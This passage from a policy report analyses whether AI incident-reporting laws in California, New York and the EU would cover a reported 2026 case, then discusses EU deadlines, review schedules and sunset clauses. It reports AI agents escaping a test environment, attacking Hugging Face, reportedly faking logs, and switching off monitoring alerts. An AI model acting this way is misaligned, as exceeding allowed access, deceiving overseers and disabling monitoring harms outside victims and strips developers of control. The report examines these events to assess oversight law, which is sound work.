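| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury | No. Nobody was injured, and the hack did not involve stolen weights |
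| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No. The conduct fits, but the known harm is far too small |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but nobody was injured |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

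The second kind depends on the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only certain types of conduct. The hack fits two of these types, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The definition also requires a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Property includes intangible property such as data, but nothing suggests losses on that scale.

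In the month of the hack, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the fourth kind in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found doubt about each of its elements.

*Deception.* The models got around OpenAI's controls, but a model can do that without deceiving anyone. In July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The faked logs reported in August make it much easier to argue that they deceived someone.

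The law excludes deception that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED overstated this exclusion by describing it as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a closed environment, not to elicit deception of OpenAI or an attack on an outside company. Some of the events in May also happened during training, so the exclusion would not apply to them.

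Arnold and Llerena consider *increased catastrophic risk* the hardest element to meet. The hack did little financial damage and fell far short of the mass harm the law describes. They also point out that most improvements in AI make autonomous attacks more dangerous, so greater capability alone can't be enough to meet this element. But the hack showed that a model would carry out a real attack on its own initiative, which is one of the types of conduct in the definition. The law doesn't specify a baseline for the increase in risk, so a court could decide either way.

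The incident must also involve a model above SB 53's compute threshold, and neither model's training compute appears to be public.

California's explanation was much shorter. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He had already told lawmakers that the companies' disclosures were voluntary. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report each time an AI company has a cybersecurity incident. Neither of them discussed the four kinds of incident one by one. The state's conclusion was reasonable given what people knew in July, but the case for a duty to report was stronger by the end of August.

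The gap was partly deliberate. Amendments in 2025 limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a California Legislature bill analysis. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the hack. He may be right, because SB 1047 counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as a reportable incident. But the bill covered such incidents only if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection.

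#### What a report would have added

If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If that period began on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public. The report would have needed to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualified, a short description, and whether the company had been using the model internally. It would have been exempt from California's public records law. At the hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, thought the voluntary disclosures were probably more useful than anything SB 53 would have produced.

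That criticism of the form is fair, but a legal duty would still have mattered. OpenAI had to explain itself because Hugging Face had already announced the attack. If the victim had been a small firm that never noticed it, OpenAI could have kept quiet without breaking SB 53's reporting rule.

A later event at OpenAI comes closer to the fourth kind. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that California's attorney general noted OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. These agents were doing ordinary work, so the exclusion for evaluations would probably not apply. Incident reports to the state are confidential, so it is unknown whether OpenAI filed one.

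### New York and the European Union

Neither New York's RAISE Act nor the Illinois law was in force yet. Both use California's definition of a critical safety incident, as Arnold and Llerena note, so the same doubts would have arisen under them. New York's legislature had passed a broader definition, closer to the one in SB 1047, but the amendments of March 2026 replaced it.

RAISE sets a shorter deadline than SB 53. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has happened, or of learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. SB 53 allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, so a company could argue that it has discovered nothing until its investigation is complete. That argument is harder to make under RAISE's reasonable-belief test. Under RAISE, OpenAI would have had to report by 23 July, but only if the facts it had on 20 July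 pointed to a critical safety incident.

The EU's rules are broader in the harm they cover. Under the AI Act, the serious incidents that providers of systemic-risk models must report are those that lead, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
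- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines, including a separate one for serious cybersecurity breaches. It gives a company five days to send a first report after learning that its model was involved in such a breach. For the hack, the deadline would have been 25 July.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
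|---|---|---|---|
| In force in July 2026? | Yes | No, from January 2027 | Yes, but the Commission could not fine providers until 2 August |
| What developers must report | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Same as California | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches under the code |
| Is injury or mass harm necessary? | For three of the four kinds | Same as California | No |
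| When the clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that one happened or has a reasonable belief | Under the code, when the provider learns of its model's involvement |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
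| Would it cover the hack? | The state decided that it did not | Same doubts as in California | Probably, if the Act applies to the test |

#### The dispute over research

In the EU, it is unclear whether the Act applies to tests like OpenAI's. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

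Their argument is strongest for the research prototype, which OpenAI kept inside the company and never planned to sell. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June. If customers in the EU could use that preview, the model may already have been on the market when the hack happened. The Commission also treats everything built from one large pre-training run as a single model, so further tests of a model already on sale would not easily count as pre-release research.

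Supporters of a broad reading can add that the Act requires providers to reduce risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The research exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase fits an accidental escape poorly, even one that led to an attack on a real company, because the Act uses it for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory.

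OpenAI attributes most of the attack to the prototype, so a strict reading could leave the more dangerous of the two models outside the rules. This seems a bad result for a law about systemic risk, since developers usually have stronger models internally than the ones they sell. Until a court or the Commission settles this, companies can't be sure whether the five-day deadline applies to their internal tests.

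### What followed without a legal trigger

The hack still had large consequences at OpenAI, which stopped the tests involved, deactivated the prototype and redesigned its test environment. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* reported that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access.

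No law required OpenAI to pause either time. The company decided when to stop and when it had done enough to resume, as Anthropic did with its delay in November. The second pause suggests that the first repairs had not fully solved the containment problem, although OpenAI reacted faster this time.

Other companies checked their own records. Anthropic's Kyla Guru told the August hearing that OpenAI's disclosure had led the company to review about 141,000 test logs. It found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations. An outside firm running the tests had left internet access on by mistake, and the victims had names similar to those of the fictional targets. Meta also disclosed an incident. OpenAI's report therefore brought several older incidents to light, which is one of the main benefits regulators hope to get from mandatory reporting.

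In August, OpenAI asked that California's SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the bill before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Snow told lawmakers that his office was still evaluating the law's thresholds and would work with them on any changes.

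#### Attorneys general and the European Commission

State attorneys general did not need an incident report to act. According to the Iowa Attorney General (2026), a coalition of 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests until it showed that it could run them safely. Alabama, a member of the coalition, then issued a subpoena, which its attorney general announced on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

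California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also opened an investigation and sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the complaint's claim that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with mostly public material and refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

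The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which lets the state act against conduct that endangers the community. Bonta is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total only $200,000, so the orders would matter far more. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to its technical report, the independent review and a new framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour.

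By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

General powers like these can cover events that nobody thought to include in a definition, but they work slowly. Bonta sued four months after the hack and was still complaining that he didn't know how many incidents there had been. Investigators also need a reason to start, and here they had one only because Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it.

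### How much warning near misses could have given

If developers have to report an incident only after it injures people, the government will usually already know about it from the news. Arnold and Llerena make a related objection to the fourth kind of incident in SB 53. Whether a developer must report it depends on whether the model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has increased, and the developer may need a long investigation to find out. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or reveal a failure of safety measures.

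OpenAI's timeline shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a law had covered any case of a model getting around the controls meant to contain it, even if nobody was harmed. For each event that could have started the reporting period, the table shows how many days before the break-in began on 11 July a report would have been due. A negative number means the report would have been due after the break-in began.

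| Event that starts the clock | Due in 72 hours | Due in 5 days | Due in 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: a team notices unauthorised internet access | 43 | 41 | 31 |
| 27 June: a monitoring alert leads back to the tests | 11 | 9 | −1 |
| 5 July: OpenAI finds that agents control an internal service | 3 | 1 | −9 |
| 20 July: OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face | −12 | −14 | −24 |

If the reporting period starts only when the company learns of damage to an outsider, no deadline is short enough to give warning before that damage. The definition of a reportable incident therefore matters more than the number of days allowed. Under rules that cover near misses, though, the deadline matters a great deal, because a 15-day limit would have given useful warning only if OpenAI had reported the events of May.

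A warning also has to lead to action. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but doesn't give it the power to stop a test. Mandatory reporting might have helped most inside OpenAI. To meet a 72-hour deadline, the staff who saw the alert on 27 June would have had to tell lawyers and senior managers, who might have asked why the tests were still running. OpenAI could have set up this procedure without a law, and now says it is centralising its response to incidents.

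#### How many reports there would be

The figures from 2026 suggest that a carefully defined near-miss rule would not overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, which is the usual objection to such rules. Anthropic found three break-ins in about 141,000 test logs, or one in 47,000. OpenAI's roughly 80 losses of control are more numerous, but still few enough for people to read a report on each one.

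If ten developers each reported 80 incidents a year, and an analyst needed two working days to assess each report, the 800 reports would take 1,600 working days, enough for about seven full-time staff. The number of reports could grow quickly as companies run more agents, and a poor definition of "incident" would increase it much further. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, so a rule that treated each agent's actions as a separate incident would have produced about 700 reports on one event. The law would need to let developers combine related events in one report, and perhaps submit minor incidents together every few months.

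Someone also has to decide which reports are urgent. *Trust but Verify* lists how to sort incident information as one of the choices California has to make early. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a short notice first and a fuller report once they have dealt with the problem or if officials ask for one. They would also let agencies refine the definition of a reportable incident, because some kinds of event will become familiar and no longer need individual reports.

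### What aviation learned from near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain ridge on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

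The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 so that such warnings would reach more people. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report mistakes and dangerous situations to it, whether or not anyone was hurt. It now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million. Experienced pilots and controllers read and sort the reports, send urgent warnings to those who can fix the problem, and add many reports to a public database after removing identifying details.

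People have strong reasons to take part. NASA runs the system and cannot punish pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can, but it may not use the reports as evidence against them unless the reports concern an accident or a crime. Someone who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence if the FAA has not found another violation by that person in the previous five years.

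The system shows that people will report near misses in large numbers if doing so protects them, and that specialists can handle far more reports than AI companies would probably send. It is harder to show how many lives the reports have saved, because aircraft, training and air traffic control have all improved since 1976. Because the reports are voluntary, they can't be used to measure how often a given mistake happens.

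#### Protecting those who report

AI developers would need a different form of protection. The aviation system mostly protects individuals, whereas AI incident laws place the duty to report on companies. Removing the name from a report can hide one pilot among many thousands, but so few companies train frontier models that readers could often guess which one had sent it.

SB 53 provides some confidentiality. It exempts reports from the public records law, and from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of anonymized, combined incidents. But the law doesn't protect a company that reports a near miss from penalties for what the report reveals. The office can also pass reports to other agencies.

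The California lawsuit may discourage other companies from counting incidents, because the count OpenAI gave the attorney general's office became part of the case against it. However, the complaint also criticizes OpenAI for withholding information, so disclosing less would not necessarily have helped.

Aviation's compromise seems a better model than full immunity, which would let a company escape responsibility for a reckless test by reporting it. A law could bar the state from using a promptly filed report of a near miss as evidence for a fine, while still allowing penalties for deliberate violations, actual harm and false statements. It could also send the reports to a body that cannot prosecute companies, just as pilots' reports go to NASA, which cannot prosecute pilots. The attorney general could still investigate, but would have to find the evidence independently.

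### The incentive not to look

Reporting rules that depend on discovery also make a company with thorough monitoring look less safe than one that hardly checks, because it finds more incidents to report. OpenAI and Anthropic know about their break-ins because they went through large numbers of logs. Developers that have disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, or may not have looked for any.

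A simple comparison shows when a company would rather not know. Let c be the cost of finding and reporting an incident, including the bad publicity. Let s be the chance that outsiders discover an incident the company has missed, and d the cost to the company if they do. Looking is the cheaper choice when

s × d > c

If reporting costs $1 million and outsiders would discover one missed incident in ten, then d has to be more than $10 million for reporting to save the company money. SB 53 adds little to d because its largest penalty is $1 million per violation, and a company that never discovers an incident doesn't break the 15-day rule.

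Lawmakers can discourage companies from failing to look for incidents by setting minimum standards for monitoring. Arnold and Llerena argue that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law doesn't require a good one, companies have a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly. A minimum standard for monitoring might require developers to keep complete logs of internal tests, search them for signs that a model has left its environment, and record who reviewed each alert. If the company's framework promised these searches, an auditor, such as those Illinois will require, could then check whether they took place.

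Regular reports also help. If every developer has to file one each quarter, even when nothing has happened, a company can't avoid reporting by failing to notice an incident. If it reports no incidents, someone has to sign a statement saying so, which is risky if the company hasn't checked. Lawmakers could add a count of containment failures to the quarterly risk summaries that SB 53 already requires from large developers. Publishing only combined figures from several companies would reduce the embarrassment for those that search most carefully.

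Outsiders can raise s, the chance of discovery. Hugging Face found the intrusion without OpenAI's help, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a portal that accepts reports from the public as well as from developers. Victims may not know that an AI model attacked them, though, or whose model it was. Employees are more likely to know, but SB 53's whistleblower protection doesn't cover contractors. Anthropic's three break-ins happened in tests run by an outside firm, whose staff would have been among the people best placed to report them.

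## Fixed dates and scheduled reviews in EU and California law

Unlike incident reporting, a start date written into law doesn't depend on anyone noticing an incident or measuring anything, but lawmakers can move it. In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems six days before most of them were due to begin.

The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk based on how they are used, not how much compute went into them. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit and identifying people from biometric data. The rules also cover AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. Suppliers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness.

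### How the start date changed

The 2024 Act set fixed dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. Lawmakers expected companies to rely on harmonised standards, technical specifications from European standards bodies. Regulators presume that a company following such a standard meets the matching legal requirement. But the standards were late, and many member states were slow to set up enforcement authorities.

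In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the rules when this support was ready. Under the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the Commission would first decide that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. These could include standards, guidelines and common specifications, which the Commission can write itself if there is no suitable standard. For the listed uses,

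start date = the earlier of (decision + 6 months) and 2 December 2027

For regulated products, the rules would have applied 12 months after the Commission's decision, with a final date of 2 August 2028. If the Commission had decided on 1 January 2027, the rules would have applied to the listed uses from 1 July 2027 and to products from 1 January 2028. If it had never decided, the rules would have applied to each group from its final date.

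Parliament and the member states kept the final dates and deleted the decision.

| | AI Act of 2024 | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Law of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the decision, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the decision, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
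| Who can change the date | Parliament and the member states | The Commission, up to the final date | Parliament and the member states |

The new law therefore delays the rules by 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for products. Companies will not have to comply before the dates the Commission had proposed as the latest possible, even if every standard is ready by January 2027.

### Why lawmakers rejected the readiness trigger

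Parliament objected mainly that companies could not plan around an unknown date. Under the Commission's version, companies could only ever have been sure that the rules were at least six months away. PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline* (2026) quotes the committees responsible as wanting "legal certainty and predictability". The full Parliament backed fixed dates by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

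The EU's data protection bodies had also asked whether a moveable deadline would undermine legal certainty, as Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports. They accepted that some reasons for a delay might be at least partly objective, but worried about people's rights while AI kept changing.

Businesses disagreed about what should trigger the rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the start date tied to standards and official guidance. Two telecommunications groups wanted the rules to begin a year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, asked for the fixed dates that lawmakers eventually chose. Small firms probably have more to lose from a fixed date, because a large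 company can pay lawyers and engineers to interpret a requirement that has no standard yet.

The readiness trigger would also have been open to influence. The proposal didn't define "adequate", so the Commission could have decided that guidelines alone were enough, or waited for every standard. Companies help write European standards, and those that wanted a later start would have had a reason to work slowly. The final dates limited how much anyone could gain by this, since no delay could go beyond them. Fixed dates remove the incentive altogether, but the rules may then start before the standards are ready.

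### How firm a date is

Some of the Act's dates have held. The first bans applied from February 2025, the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine the providers of those models from August 2026. These rules depended less on technical standards. For general-purpose models, the EU had a code of practice ready three weeks before the duties began.

The Act's high-risk deadline applied to companies, but it failed mainly because governments and standards bodies were not ready. Missing standards made it hard for even willing companies to comply. Euronews (2025) reports that the Commission blamed both member states' failure to implement the rules and companies' need for time to adapt.

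The approaching date still put pressure on lawmakers, though mostly to postpone the rules before it arrived. The Commission proposed the law on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text, shows that the law entered into force on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal.

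The industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2026) complained that this pressure affected the rest of the law too. The Commission had combined the delay with lasting changes to the Act, so lawmakers had to settle both by August. DIGITALEUROPE asked for a separate law containing only the postponement. The criticism seems fair, because a separate law would have given lawmakers more time to consider the lasting changes.

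The Commission estimated that the new timetable could save businesses €68 million to €204 million. It did not do a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. That reason is hard to accept for a change that postpones legal protection by more than a year. A critic quoted by Euronews warned that under the proposals a biased model could deny someone a loan without the person knowing.

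#### Systems that escape permanently

According to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading* (2026), a high-risk system that is on the market before the rules start has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly, so some systems may never have to comply. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model, it can keep selling identical units.

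A company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but private employers and banks have no such deadline for their older systems. The postponement exempts another 16 months of new products. The effect depends on what counts as a significant change, since most software companies update their products often.

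#### Whether the new dates will hold

Postponing a deadline once makes the next deadline less believable. Suppose a company would save s by putting off its preparations if lawmakers delay the rules again, but would lose f through rushed work and fines if they don't. If p is the probability of another delay, waiting is the cheaper choice when

p × s > (1 − p) × f

Suppose waiting to prepare would save a company €100,000 if the deadline is postponed again, but cost it €300,000 if it isn't. The company should wait only if it thinks another delay is more than 75% likely. Each postponement makes companies think another is more likely, so more of them wait. They can then tell lawmakers that they aren't ready, which strengthens the case for another delay.

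Parliament's committees wanted the Commission to have the supporting measures in place "in due time to avoid further application delays". The new law gives the Commission until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on combining the Act with product-safety laws, and until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring systems after their sale. If another postponement took 250 days, the Commission would have to propose it by 27 March 2027 for it to take effect before 2 December. That is months before anyone would know whether the guidance was on time.

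### The reviews in Article 112

A start date brings a rule into force once, whereas Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to keep checking whether the rules are still suitable.

| Due | What the Commission reviews | How the rules could change |
|---|---|---|
| Every year from August 2025 | The listed high-risk uses and the prohibited practices | The Commission can add high-risk uses itself, within the areas already listed. A new ban needs legislation |
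| August 2028, then every four years | Whether to add new areas of high-risk use, and whether transparency duties and supervision need changing | Legislation |
| August 2028 | Whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources | Legislation or a larger budget |
| August 2028, then every three years | Whether voluntary codes of conduct work | Legislation, if the codes are not enough |
| August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate AI agency | Legislation |
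| August 2031 | How well authorities have enforced the Act | Legislation |

The Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic-risk models by delegated act "when necessary", but the yearly review doesn't cover it. The first scheduled review that clearly includes the threshold is the general one in 2029. The Commission must also report on whether it should keep its power to adopt delegated acts. That report is due by about November 2028, nine months before the power's first five-year term ends, and the power continues automatically unless Parliament or the member states object.

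The 2026 law delayed the start of the high-risk rules but left the review dates in Article 112 unchanged. Under the original timetable, the Commission would have had two years of experience with the rules for listed uses and one year with those for regulated products by the time of the August 2028 reviews. Now it will have only eight months with the rules for listed uses, and the rules for products will start on the day the reviews are due. The Commission could easily conclude that it is too early to judge, and the next four-yearly review would not come until 2032.

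#### What came of the first reviews

Two yearly reviews have fallen due, in August 2025 and August 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission sent its findings to Parliament and the member states, as Article 112 requires. Its November 2025 proposal did not change the listed uses or the prohibited practices.

Lawmakers then added two bans to that proposal, one on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent and one on systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026. The Council's text mentions the duty to keep the prohibited practices under review, but it gives the spread of these systems as the reason for the bans and cites no review findings. Public anger over cases like the Grok deepfakes probably had more influence than the yearly review. It also helped that lawmakers could add the bans to legislation already under way instead of waiting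 for a new proposal.

### California's recommendations and New York's rulemaking

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department can therefore propose changes to both the 10^26 FLOP threshold and the $500 million revenue test. It must consider how far in advance developers can know whether the law covers them, how simple the tests are, and whether outsiders can check the result.

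Unlike the EU's yearly review, this review focuses on the part of the law most likely to go out of date. But the department only sends a report to the legislature, which doesn't have to vote on it. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, so there is no record yet of how lawmakers respond.

New York's RAISE Act lets the Department of Financial Services make rules to carry out the law. The department could decide how companies should count training compute or what their filings must contain without waiting for the legislature. But the act itself sets the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds, and an agency normally can't change a number set by statute unless the statute allows it. New York can therefore probably update the details faster than California, though both states need legislation to change the thresholds.

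### How long a change takes

Suppose a technical advance makes a rule out of date just after a review. Nobody has to look at the rule again until the next review, and any change then takes more time. If I is the interval between reviews and L is the time needed to change the rule, then

longest wait = I + L

If the advance comes at a random point between reviews, the average wait is I/2 + L. Both formulas leave out the time the review takes and any grace period for companies.

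For EU legislation, L is about 8 months based on the 2026 amendment, which took 250 days. The amendment moved quickly because a deadline was approaching and most lawmakers agreed on a delay. The original AI Act took more than 39 months from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force. A delegated act can be quicker. After the Commission adopts one, Parliament and the member states have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months.

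Most new California laws take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass. If the legislature acted on a January report that same year, the new definition would apply 12 months after the report.

The number of new models gives an idea of how much AI could change during each wait. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply about 40 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2027, and 23 above 10^26. The table applies these yearly rates to the whole wait, using the 10^25 rate for the EU and the 10^26 rate for California.

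| Route | Review interval | Time to change the rule | Longest wait | New models during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU yearly review, then a delegated act | 12 months | At least 3 months | 15 months | 50 |
| EU yearly review, then a law as fast as the 2026 amendment | 12 months | 8 months | 20 months | 67 |
| California yearly report, then a law | 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 46 |
| EU four-yearly review, then a law as fast as the 2026 amendment | 48 months | 8 months | 56 months | 187 |
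| EU four-yearly review, then a law as slow as the original Act | 48 months | 39 months | 87 months | 290 |

The totals for the longer waits are probably too low, since Kumar and Manning expect more new models each year. The comparison matters less for the EU's high-risk uses than for California's definitions. A tool for screening job applicants can be unfair whether it runs on this year's model or last year's, but a definition of "frontier model" depends on how developers train their models. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, training a model to a given level of ability will take a ninth of the compute by the end of California's 24 months.

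Even the fastest legislation is slow compared with AI development. In the 250 days the EU took to postpone its rules, OpenAI and Anthropic alone released at least five leading models: GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. When the Commission proposed the delay, no model in AISI's results had completed an attack on The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated network. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had done so in three of ten attempts.

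More frequent reviews would help only if someone could act on them quickly. California could ask for a report every three months, but a new definition would still usually have to wait until the following January. If the Department of Technology could change the definition itself, and public consultation took six months, the longest wait would fall from 24 months to 18 with yearly reviews or 9 with quarterly ones.

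### Postponing or ignoring a review

Supporters of scheduled reviews can argue that developers cannot avoid them. A company can split a training run or choose an easy test to stay below a threshold, but changing its models will not delay a review due on 1 January. Reviews also cover dangers that nobody had thought to measure when lawmakers wrote the rule.

Developers can't use technical tricks to change when a scheduled review starts, but they can influence its result by choosing what to disclose. To decide whether 10^26 FLOP is still the right threshold, California's Department of Technology needs to know how much compute recent models used and what they can do, which is much the same information that a compute threshold relies on.

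Companies can also lobby for a review to be postponed or for its findings to be set aside. Lawmakers can easily move a legal date once enough of them want to, as they did with the EU's high-risk rules. Postponing a review would probably be even easier, because few voters would notice. Officials could also miss the date without any change to the law. Parliament or a member state could take the Commission to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to act, but the case would take far longer than the review.

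The simplest option is to ignore a completed review. The EU's compute threshold, for example, did not change after the Joint Research Centre's work on how to classify models. California's legislature can ignore the department's report without explaining why, and companies that benefit from an old definition need only persuade lawmakers to do nothing.

EU delegated acts take effect unless Parliament or the member states object, so opponents have to win a vote to stop them. California could similarly let the department's recommended definitions take effect after a few months unless the legislature rejected them. To prevent the department from weakening the law this way, lawmakers could limit how far it may raise a threshold without a vote.

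## Sunset clauses, under which rules lapse unless renewed

A rule with a sunset clause ends if lawmakers do nothing, whereas a rule with only a scheduled review stays in force. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) points out that this default is the only formal difference between temporary and permanent laws, because a legislature can always extend a temporary law or repeal a permanent one.

The default matters because passing any law is difficult. Suppose two rules are equally good, one permanent and one with a three-year sunset, and that in every three-year period Congress has a 10% chance of agreeing to repeal a rule and a 70% chance of agreeing to renew it. The permanent rule then has a 90% chance of surviving each period, and the rule with the sunset has a 70% chance. Their chances of surviving nine years are 73% and 34%.

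The effect of a lapse on safety depends on which rule expires. In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years. Some members later proposed making the ban permanent, but Congress let it lapse in 2004, without anyone having to win a repeal vote. An AI safety duty with a sunset clause could end the same way.

When a federal ban on state laws expires, states can protect people again. But the ban may not expire on schedule. Gersen mentions a 1998 law that stopped states from taxing internet access. It was meant to last three years, but Congress kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016.

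### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

No major AI duty has reached a sunset date yet, but Congress has considered two time-limited bans on state AI laws. The House passed the first in May 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main tax and spending bill. For ten years after enactment, it would have barred states and local governments from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the text quoted in Hung (2026).

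Supporters argued that fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies competing with China, and that a pause would give Congress time to write a national law. But the moratorium included no national safety rules to replace the state ones, and forty state attorneys general from both parties objected that it would leave consumers unprotected. In the Senate, supporters tied the moratorium to broadband funding and agreed to shorten it to five years, but that compromise soon collapsed. On 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and the rest of the bill became law three days later.

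Ten years is a long time in AI. OpenAI did not exist ten years before the House vote. Gersen expects interest groups to treat a law with a ten-year term as permanent until the end date gets close, so the sunset would have put little pressure on Congress to write national rules. The moratorium would probably also have stopped California from enforcing SB 53.

### The three-year draft of June 2026

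The second proposal combines a shorter ban with federal duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. According to MLex's *US Reps. Obernolte, Trahan unveil framework to preempt state AI development laws* (2026), it would bar states for three years from adopting or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

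DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that "development" covers what a developer does before deploying a model. States could still regulate AI products in use, such as companion chatbots, and enforce laws that apply to everyone. But the ban could block the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft would create similar federal duties in their place, including an audit of large developers every six months. These duties would also end after three years.

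Obernolte and Trahan argued that AI risks cross state lines and that people's protection shouldn't depend on their zip code. Erin Houchin, a Republican who backed the draft, warned that a patchwork of state laws could make the country fall behind China (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The law firm Taft said the sunset looks like a compromise between people who want uniform rules and people who want states to keep their power (PYMNTS, *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition*, 2026).

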